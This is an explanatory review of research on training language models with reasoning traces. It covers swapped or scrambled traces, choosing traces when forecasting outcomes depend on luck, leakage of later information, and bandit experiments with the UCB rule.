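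*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on traces written by a larger one, including traces that ended in wrong answers. On competition mathematics, the small models learned more even from the wrong-answer traces than from correct solutions written by people. Gemma-2-2B reached 23% with model-written traces and 17% with the human solutions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text resembling its own, and that a trace with a wrong answer often contains many sound steps.

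Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces that reached the right answer and 16% after training on traces that reached a wrong one, and two other models showed similar gaps. Chandra and colleagues also cite Havrilla and Iyer's earlier finding that many isolated slips in the training traces do little harm, but even a few logical errors that spoil every later step hurt performance.

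### Traces from unrelated problems

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total distance, so a program could check every step the model wrote. In the "swapped" version of the training data, each maze came with the trace for a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original one.

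Each model was trained on 500,000 mazes, either all corridor mazes without loops or all grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of new mazes solved, including cave-like mazes, a type that no model was trained on.

| Training mazes and target | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors, path only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 |
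| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others in this comparison. The comparison has no filler condition, so it can't separate the effect of the traces' form from the effect of extra tokens.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded results, improved accuracy but did not make valid traces more common. The swapped corridor model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% without the model producing a valid trace. The random-wall model that had learned from correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on the kind of maze it was trained on, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

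In another test with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when a small share were swapped, then recovered as the share approached 100%. One explanation is that a model can learn to ignore traces if they are always irrelevant, but cannot identify the irrelevant ones when they are mixed with relevant ones. If so, training on a firm's archive with a few misleading notes could do more harm than training on one in which every note is useless.

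### When the content becomes necessary

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap on synthetic school mathematics and got a different result. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then asks how many organs are in the marsh. Each sentence of the trace calculates one quantity. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. They also scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest readable.

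| Training target | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Whole trace scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped traces | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answers zero would score about 15%, so the swapped models had learned almost nothing useful for the harder problems. They also did worse than models without traces. The gap was widest on problems of medium difficulty. On problems with eight operations, the model without traces got 85% right and the swapped model got 66%.

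Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those for mazes because the tasks require different amounts of step-by-step calculation. A new type of maze still fits on the same grid, whereas each extra operation in a word problem lengthens the chain of calculations. A model can work out a short chain internally, whatever it writes, but when the chain is too long for that, it has to write down real intermediate results. This explanation also fits the results with scrambled traces, where the model can work out the first few quantities without writing them legibly, but not most of them.

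Training on valid traces didn't guarantee valid output. When the model trained on them answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of grammar and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Most of these errors happened not to affect the answer, because the model had used a wrong quantity with the same value as the right one, or had later multiplied the mistake by zero. Such coincidences are common because the problems use only the numbers 0 to 22. These cases show how checking only the answer can miss a wrong step, but they are weaker evidence that the model had found the answer some other way.

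### Partial traces and patterns of reasoning

Even if some of a trace's content matters, a developer may be able to leave part of it out. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the beginning and end of each trace and dropped the middle. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests after training on 1,000 problems.

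| Part of the trace kept | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Beginning only | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| End only | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| Random steps | 70.9 | 58.2 |

The gains over full traces are small, and one of the three tests has only 30 problems, so the safer conclusion is that dropping the middle did not lower scores. Traces usually set out the problem at the beginning and settle the answer at the end, with repeated checks and dead ends often in the middle. Having another model compress the traces worked far worse, reducing the larger model's score to 60.1. Neatly summarizing an expert's reasoning may therefore remove much of what makes that reasoning useful for training.

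The kind of reasoning in the trace also affects what the model learns. For *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only traces with correct answers. All four models they trained did better with the gpt-oss traces. Average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 29.5% to 50.5% for Llama3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1 often proposed one idea after another without following any of them far, while gpt-oss spent more of its steps on deduction.

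The two teachers differ in many ways, so a comparison within the DeepSeek traces is more informative. Removing the 20% of traces with the most branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4% to 59.4%. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered it to 54.5%. Deleting a random tenth of the steps did more damage to the gpt-oss traces than to the DeepSeek traces, as one would expect if the gpt-oss steps depended more closely on one another.

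Applying this preference for direct deduction to forecasting would be risky. A mathematics problem has one answer, so an abandoned alternative is often wasted effort, but a forecaster needs to consider several possible futures. Even in the manatee problems, some redundancy helped when the problems were longer. Models trained on traces that calculated every quantity, needed or not, scored lower than models trained on minimal traces at 15 operations, but at 23 operations they scored 67% to 69%, compared with 47% to 59% for the minimal-trace models.

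### A structured belief in a forecasting agent

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested the effect of structure in forecasting, a noisy field, but without training. The agent searches the web for up to ten steps. After each search, it rewrites a structured belief containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. In the ablation, the agent kept its full search history but did not write the belief.

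Murphy used 200 prediction-market questions and 200 questions about data series such as share prices, all from late 2025, and averaged five attempts at each. The paper reports a "Brier index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better. The market columns below show the index converted back to the ordinary Brier score. The overall column keeps the index because it averages the two kinds of question.

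| Model | Market questions, no belief | Market questions, with belief | Change in overall index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.3) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

The belief clearly helped both Gemini models on market questions but did not help GPT-5.4. On data questions it made little difference to any of the models. The models also saw the market price, which would have scored about 0.034 on its own. Without the belief, both Gemini models scored worse than the price. The belief may have helped partly by keeping their forecasts closer to the price. Consistent with this, the spread between repeated attempts fell by about two thirds for both.

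Murphy notes that the belief might also have led to better search queries, which the experiment could not rule out. The experiment also didn't test a belief with false evidence, shuffled entries or filler of the same length. It shows that asking for a structured belief can improve some models' forecasts when they answer, but not whether the content or the format was responsible, or whether training on such beliefs would improve a model.

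Murphy also tried a stricter format on 80 questions. A model rated how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and Bayes' rule combined the ratings. The best version had a Brier score of 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the ordinary written belief on the same evidence, so a formally correct procedure did not remove the need for good judgements about the evidence. Murphy had chosen the Bayesian version's settings on these same questions, which should have favoured it.

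### Would anything correct a false rule?

Corrupted traces could plausibly be harmless in forecasting too. The maze models trained on swapped traces learned to ignore the content of those traces because the correct path always came afterward. If a developer pairs flawed traces with good target forecasts, such as market prices, a model might learn to ignore the flaws in the same way. Much of the benefit could then come from habits that don't depend on particular facts, such as listing the evidence on both sides. Later training on outcomes could also correct mistakes the traces introduced.

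But this argument rests mainly on the maze and question-answering experiments, in which the researchers always supplied the right answer. Results were mixed when the traces ended in wrong answers too. Those traces still helped with competition mathematics, but on Countdown models learned much less from them than from correct ones. In forecasting, the target usually comes from the same reasoning as the trace. Suppose an analyst believes that 60% of bills that clear committee become law, when the true figure is 30%. The analyst's traces state the false rule and end in forecasts near 60%, so training on them reinforces the mistake through both the reasoning and the forecast. Unlike randomised digits, this error is in the same direction every time, so it is what the model is most likely to learn.

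Outcomes would correct this rule only slowly. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score 0.09 worse than the correct 30%, but luck typically moves the gap on a single bill by about 0.27. The average gap would reach twice its standard error after about 37 independent bills, or about 340 if the analyst's forecast were 40%. In mathematics, checking one answer can expose a mistake of this kind. The danger is therefore greatest in fields with few outcomes to check, where advocates of trace training also expect the largest benefits.

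No study in a noisy field appears to have run the full set of controls. A study of simulated trading tried to match the length of the outputs, but this addresses only the possibility that extra tokens explain the benefit. Tests that cut short a trained model's trace don't show what the model learned from traces in training. A direct experiment would train the same model on the same forecasting questions with original traces, false base rates, shuffled steps, traces from other questions, filler of equal length and no trace. The false-base-rate version would need two runs, one with the original forecasts as targets and one with forecasts recalculated from the false rates. The first would show whether the model can ignore false rates when the targets are sound, and the second would show how much false rates harm its forecasts when nothing in the training data contradicts them.

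## Choosing good traces when luck affects the outcome

If a false rule in the training traces can go uncorrected for years, a developer needs to pick out good traces before training. The usual method in mathematics is to keep the traces that reach the right answer, but in forecasting and trading this also keeps traces that were right only by luck.

### The usual recipe

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this filter into a training loop that needs questions with known answers and about ten worked examples.

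1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they reveal the correct answer and ask for a trace that leads to it. They call this step rationalization. They then remove the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining traces, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

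The loop helped GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on five-option commonsense questions. GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with filtered traces, and 72.5% with both filtered traces and rationalization. On school mathematics, the scores were 5.8%, 10.1%, and 10.7%, so rationalization added little there.

The filter relies on traces with right answers being better than traces with wrong ones. This was only partly true even on the commonsense questions, because a guess is right one time in five. Some of the model's traces for correct answers asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question without giving a reason. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor traces, and they call filtering these out an open problem.

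Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and half are careless, and only traces that reach the right answer are kept for training. In mathematics, sound traces might be right 90% of the time and careless ones 5%, so about 95% of the kept traces would be sound. On yes-or-no forecasts, the figures might be 65% and 50%, so only 57% would be sound. If the trained model then wrote sound and careless traces in the same proportions as its training data, forecasting would need eleven rounds of filtering and training, each on new questions, to reach 95%.

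Chai and colleagues looked for this problem in real forecasts. They checked 150 records of leading models researching 30 open Polymarket questions by hand for errors such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability. Forecasts with such errors favored the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but filtering by outcome would have removed few of the errors in this sample.

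### A worse forecast that usually wins

When the answer is a probability, we can't filter traces by whether they are right or wrong, so a natural substitute is to keep the trace whose forecast was closer to what happened. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and trace A ends in a forecast of 70% and trace B in a forecast of 90%.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier score of A | Brier score of B | Closer trace |
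|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.01 | B |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.81 | A |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.25 | |

B is worse by 0.04 points on average, and no better than forecasting 50% on every question. But it comes closer to the outcome 70% of the time.

The gap between the two scores is 0.08 in B's favour when the event happens and 0.32 in A's favour when it doesn't. These two values are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation of the gap is

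0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18.

A developer needs (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² = 84 independent questions like this one for the average gap of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error.

Those 84 questions help only if the developer adds up the scores. But if the developer picks the closer trace on each question, B will win about 59 of the 84 comparisons, and about 700 of 1,000, so more data makes the wrong preference look more certain. This happens because a ranking gives a win by 0.08 the same weight as a loss by 0.32. A forecast of 100% would also beat A 70% of the time, so the ranking doesn't discourage extreme forecasts. Outcome training with a proper scoring rule avoids this problem because the reward includes the size of the loss.

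Each trace answers one question and so gets only one score, but a developer can total the scores for whatever produced the traces, such as an analyst, a prompt or a model. With enough questions, the developer could choose between two analysts by their total scores and keep all of the better one's traces, including those that turned out badly.

### Keeping traces that beat the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early forecasting system whose developers saw this danger and tried to limit it. They collected 3,762 training questions from five forecasting sites, each of which combines its users' forecasts into a crowd forecast. They then had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 73,632 traces, varying the prompts and the news articles, and kept 13,253.

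The researchers kept a trace only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's. Because this rule could make the model overconfident, they also dropped any forecast that differed from the crowd's by more than 0.15. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to produce the target.

A simple example shows the effect of these safeguards. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and the model's forecasts are equally often 55% and 85%. Selection keeps the 85% forecasts if the event happens and the 55% forecasts if it doesn't, so over many such events the kept forecasts average 76%. Averaging them with the crowd forecast lowers this to 73%. Without the 0.15 limit, selection could also keep forecasts of 45% and 95%, and these would average 80%. The safeguards remove most of the bias, but they need a good crowd forecast, which many decisions don't have.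 They also weaken trace-answer consistency, since a trace whose reasoning supports 85% now ends with an answer of 77.5%.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples, a limit set by their budget. The full system combined three forecasts from this model with three from a newer version of GPT-4 that they had not fine-tuned.

| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
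| Without the fine-tuned model | 0.186 |
| Without the fine-tuned model or news search | 0.206 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |

Fine-tuning improved the score by 0.007, about a third as much as news search did. The standard errors were 0.002 to 0.003, so the gain is probably real but small. GPT-3.5, a weaker model trained on all 13,253 traces, scored 0.183 on its own. The system's remaining calibration errors came mostly from overly cautious forecasts, so the filter did not leave it overconfident overall.

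But Halawi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen traces. The improvement could have come from practice at writing forecasts in the right format, with the filter adding little.

### Ranking pairs of traces by the outcome

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used yes-or-no Polymarket questions that had resolved between July and mid-December 2024. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each wrote two traces per question with different forecasts, giving 18,854 traces on 9,427 questions. The researchers ranked the traces in each pair by how close their forecasts were to the outcome, so if the event didn't happen, a trace ending in 4% ranked above one ending in 8%.

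They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked response more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely. A setting called β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. If B ranks above A in 70% of similar cases, a model that fitted these preferences exactly would multiply the odds of writing B instead of A by

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β).

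With the paper's β of 0.1, that factor is about 4,800. Real training stops well short of an exact fit, but the formula shows how a modest majority of lucky wins can become a strong preference.

The control models had the same news and traces, but the researchers ranked their pairs at random, so the models learned nothing from the outcomes. The table shows results on 2,300 questions that resolved after the training period. A score below 0.05 means the forecast was within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means it missed by more than 71 points.

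| Model | Average Brier score | Scores below 0.05 | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, before training | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4, random ranking | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4, ranked by outcome | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, before training | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, random ranking | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked by outcome | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

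Ranking by outcome improved both models significantly more than random ranking did, and brought them level with the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Phi-4's control, which used random ranking, still improved about a third as much, and the researchers think it had learned from the news articles.

Very accurate forecasts and large misses both became more common, as we would expect from the worked example. Trace B always produces one or the other, because it scores either 0.01 or 0.81, while trace A scores 0.09 or 0.49 and produces neither. A model that learns to prefer traces like B will therefore produce more of both.

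This made the average worse in the worked example but better in the experiment, probably because the models had been too cautious. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% worsens the score by 0.32 if the event doesn't happen and improves it by 0.08 if it does, so the average improves only if the event happens more than four times as often as it doesn't. In the worked example the ratio is 2.3 to one. Phi-4 made very accurate forecasts 15.3 percentage points more often than its control and large misses 2.4 points more often, a ratio of about six to one. The news also came from two weeks before each question resolved, when many outcomes may have been nearly settled, which would justify confident forecasts.

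The experiment therefore shows that outcome rankings can help an underconfident model on questions where little is left to luck, but not whether the model's reasoning improved. A simple formula that moved the control model's forecasts away from 50% might have produced some of the same gain, but the researchers didn't try one. Training used only the ranking of forecasts by how far they were from the outcome, and squaring those distances doesn't change the ranking. This is a reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that the squared error in the Brier score limits overconfidence.

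### When many outcomes depend on one event

The figure of 84 questions holds only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whoever wins. If two other forecasters are each certain that a different candidate will win, one scores 0 and the other scores 1. A developer who keeps the traces with the best record will always keep those of the forecaster who picked the winner, even though that forecaster's expected score on the next such election is 0.5.

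*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a winner's curse. It cites the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each answer. In Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger's experiment, the training period included the November 2024 US presidential election. Traces that treated Donald Trump's victory as certain may have ranked higher on many related questions at once.

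Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single event decides the result. The same precaution would help when choosing traces, but it is hard to apply in fields with few known outcomes, where a developer may have only one or two such periods.

### Traces written after the fact

STaR's rationalization step, in which the model is shown the correct answer and writes a trace that reaches it, causes a different problem. The step can work in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question, so the trace can still be a valid derivation. But the success of the SpaceX flight did not follow from the evidence available in December 2023, so a model that has to write a trace predicting it must exaggerate that evidence or use later information.

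Rationalization can also replace sound reasoning when an unlikely outcome occurs. Even calibrated forecasts of 78% miss 22 times in 100, and STaR would treat these misses as mistakes and replace each trace with one that predicts the failure. The model would then learn to treat surprises as predictable. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes more generally that STaR's focus on accuracy often worsens calibration substantially.

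Training on traces written with sight of the answer can do harm even in mathematics. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on such traces with one trained on traces written without the answer. Neither model could see the answers during the test. The first model stated the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the second. It also scored worse and wrote longer traces than the second model, although the traces it was trained on were shorter.

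Telling the writer to disregard the answer doesn't solve this. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that such instructions tie the reasoning more closely to the answer, much as people who try not to think of something keep thinking of it.

Traces written after the result is known can still be useful when the result is a reliable guide to the cause. For *SynthPert* (2025), one model was given the results of gene experiments and wrote explanations for them, and a second model kept only the explanations it graded "excellent". In a later comparison, training on traces of this kind raised accuracy from 40% to 62%. Researchers can repeat a gene experiment and expect a similar result, which is not true of an election. Developers can also write a trace for a decision without knowing how it turned out, as with the reconstructed rationales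 used to train the trading model Trading-R1. Such a trace may misstate the reasons for the decision, but it doesn't have to include information from after the decision was made.

### Outcomes that the model remembers

Memorised outcomes can influence a trace even when nobody has supplied the answer, and filtering makes this worse. A model that has memorised that an event happened can forecast 99%. If traces are ranked by how close their forecasts are to the outcome, that forecast ranks above any more cautious one.

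Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether instructions can prevent this. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only information from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest resolved after every model's had. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them.

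Human forecasters scored about the same on the older questions (0.232) as on the newer ones (0.243), while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24, so easier questions alone don't explain the models' better scores on the older set. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 gave a more direct test, because DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period and GPT-5.1's didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, even though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

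When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, an automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of traces. People who reviewed a sample of 36 agreed with the check 94% of the time. Reasoning models had slightly cleaner traces than the others but a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. In one case, a Gemini model considered whether Russia and Ukraine would agree a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its trace gave a rough starting point of 10% to 20%, but it forecast 4%. Nothing in that trace violates the instruction, and the lower number could have come from good judgement or from memory of what happened.

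Li and colleagues conclude that models should forecast questions that resolved after their training data ended. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger followed this rule in training. Halawi and colleagues followed it for their test questions but not for their training questions, all of which had resolved before June 2023. The training data of the models that wrote the traces may have included many of the results, so some of the 13,253 traces may have beaten the crowd through recall. The 0.15 limit would have removed the most obvious cases, such as a forecast of 99% when the crowd was at 60%.

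### Auditing traces claim by claim

Leakage can also enter through the evidence. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can give away answers too. One of Halawi and colleagues' test questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by early 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of their dataset had this flaw.

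Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a way to find leaks in the text of a trace. Their software splits the trace into separate claims and searches for the earliest date on which each could have been public. It then estimates how much each claim matters by running the forecast with different subsets of claims. The Shapley value φ of a claim is the average change in the forecast's score when that claim joins the others, over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is

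Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i dates from after the forecast and 0 otherwise. Suppose a SpaceX trace dated December 2023 contains two legitimate claims with values of 0.05 each and a claim that the February test went well, with a value of 0.30. Only one claim in three leaks, but the leakage rate is 75%.

The researchers measured leakage on 2,769 questions with three models. On 1,942 older questions, leakage rates were 1.0% to 5.2% when the models were told to use only information from before the cutoff date. Adding a search engine with a date filter raised the rates to between 4.7% and 13.1%. On newer questions, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised, the rates with search were 17% to 19%, so those leaks must have come from the retrieved documents.

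Reducing leakage lowered performance more on some tasks than on others. In one test, a model ranked groups of five shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the first shock of the Covid-19 pandemic. A random order would score 0.5 on average and a perfect one 1. With date-filtered search the model scored 0.724, but 73.3% of the reasoning behind its rankings relied on leaked information. Zhang and colleagues then had the software check every claim, search again where it found leaks, and build the final answer only from claims that passed. Leakage fell to 12.2% and the score to 0.613. On Supreme Court cases, the same procedure cut leakage from 32.5% to 5.9% but lowered the score only from 0.835 to 0.818, because most of the information that helps predict a ruling is public long before the ruling.

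A developer could use such an audit to reject contaminated traces before training. But the audit covers only what the trace states, and Li and colleagues found signs of memory in forecasts whose traces looked clean. A model that builds its final answer from approved claims may still remember how the shares performed. Developers who use an audit therefore still need recent questions.

### Choosing traces without outcomes

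Another approach is to grade traces without knowing the outcome. Chai and colleagues had a model grade forecasting traces this way, based on the quality of their searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and records. A trace segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, received a reward of −1. They used these grades to train a 35-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. On 229 questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, PPO improved the model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151, and GRPO improved it to 0.176.

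The grades worked less well with PPO when the model kept all its research in one long context instead of writing regular summaries. The score in that setup barely changed, going from 0.198 to 0.197. The researchers didn't compare the grades with an outcome reward under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show which works better.

*Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) selected traces using the model's own uncertainty instead of a grader. The task was to predict whether switching off most of one gene's activity would make another gene more active, less active or neither. Laboratory results are expensive, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write nine traces for each of 48,000 cases. They measured how much the nine traces differed in meaning and how improbable the words of the main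 trace were under the model, then multiplied the two to get an uncertainty score. They kept the least uncertain tenth of cases for each of the three answers and trained Qwen3-32B on the main traces.

| Training traces | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Random tenth | 48% |
| All 48,000 | 52% |
| Least uncertain tenth | 57% |
| Traces chosen with laboratory results | 62% |

Using a tenth of the data, the filter closed half the gap between training on all the traces and training with real results. One advantage for forecasting is that a filter on agreement doesn't have to favour extreme forecasts. If all nine traces end in 70%, they agree even though the event is uncertain.

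But agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Predictions in the selected tenth of traces were right 45% of the time, compared with 42% for the full set. (An appendix lists 25% and 22% for what appear to be the same sets, also a three-point gain.) Even the most confident 1% were right only 49% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for the rarer answers. When a selected trace predicted that a gene would become more active, it was right 12% of the time.

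A model can be confidently wrong in forecasting too. If it has learned the false 60% rule about bills that clear committee, all nine of its traces may repeat it, and the filter will favor them over traces that express doubt. Stoisser and colleagues suggest adding a small number of real results as a check.

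## Results on repeated choices: bandits and simulated trading

Developers can choose reasoning traces more easily when they can tell a good decision from a lucky one. They can do this in simulations where they set the odds themselves, and several groups have compared training methods on repeated choices of this kind. Others have applied similar methods to simulated trading, where nobody knows the best decision and it is much harder to tell what a model has learned.

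### Bandits and the UCB rule

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options called arms, after the lever on a slot machine. Each arm pays out at a fixed rate that the player doesn't know. A greedy player, who always pulls the arm with the best record so far, may never find out that another arm is better, while one who keeps trying every arm learns their rates but wastes pulls on bad ones.

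The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule balances the two by giving each arm a score and pulling the arm with the highest one:

score = average payout + C × √(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, t is the total number of pulls so far, and C sets how much the rule explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for an untried arm, so the rule starts by trying every arm once.

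Suppose three arms each pay a dollar or nothing, C is 0.5, and the player has made 20 pulls.

| Arm | Pulls | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |

A greedy player would pull A, but the UCB rule pulls C because two pulls are too few to judge it by. If C then pays nothing, its average drops to 0.33 and its score to 0.84, so the rule goes back to A, which now scores 0.88. Each pull of A shrinks A's bonus, while the rising ln t increases C's. If A keeps paying at its average rate, the rule pulls C again after about three more pulls.

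UCB is a convenient teacher for a language model because its choices depend only on counts and averages available to the model, and a trace can state the whole calculation. This is close to the ideal case for traces in Altabaa and colleagues' theory, since one worked calculation is nearly enough to identify the rule.

### Copying an expert with and without its reasoning

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, recorded 32,000 runs of the UCB rule with 50 pulls each, or 1.6 million decisions in total. They prepared one training set that contained only the chosen arm, and another that also listed the number of pulls, the average and the score for every arm. Fine-tuning on either set produced a model with about the same regret as UCB.

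The traces therefore added nothing measurable here, but the conditions suited decision-only training. The rule is simple, the teacher never makes a mistake, and 1.6 million decisions are far more than any election forecaster or investment committee could supply. The theory predicts that traces help most when examples are few, but the experiment did not vary the number of examples. Schmied and colleagues expect traces to help more on harder tasks.

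Reasoning made a large difference when models had to learn from payouts. In one study, Gemma 2 models could write up to 256 tokens before each pull, and reinforcement learning rewarded the pulls that paid well. This training lowered regret for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model. When the smaller model had to answer without reasoning, the same training barely brought it to the level the untrained model reached with reasoning.

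One likely reason is that a model can't learn from an arm it never pulls. With ten arms and no reasoning, untrained models of all sizes tried only about a quarter of the arms in 50 pulls. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. Making the models try every arm at the start improved their results more than any other change, and the 27-billion-parameter model then almost matched UCB. Adding a bonus to the reward for each new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret.

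The comparison doesn't separate the content of the reasoning from its length, because the version without reasoning could write only 16 tokens. A model instructed to reason but limited to 16 or 64 tokens also did badly. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one.

### Knowing the rule and following it

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether a model acts on its own reasoning. They asked Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and choose accordingly. It made 50 choices in each of 64 bandits. They counted its reasoning as correct if the arm it scored highest was the right one, even if the arithmetic was approximate.

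The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But in those cases it took the greedy arm 58% of the time, the arm with the highest score only 21% of the time, and something else the remaining 21%. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy arm, and an appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning, but neither figure changes the conclusion.)

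A choice counted as greedy if it had the highest score among the arms already tried. Once a player has tried every arm, that choice also has the highest score overall, and the researchers counted it as optimal. So greedy mistakes happened only while at least one arm was untried and therefore had an infinite score. Recognising an untried arm takes no arithmetic, which makes the 87% less impressive and the failure to choose such an arm more striking.

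In the one example the paper prints, after 11 pulls on two buttons, the model wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then said that green, one of the two it had already tried, had the highest score. The trace contained the right information, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, an inconsistency between trace and answer that any reader could catch.

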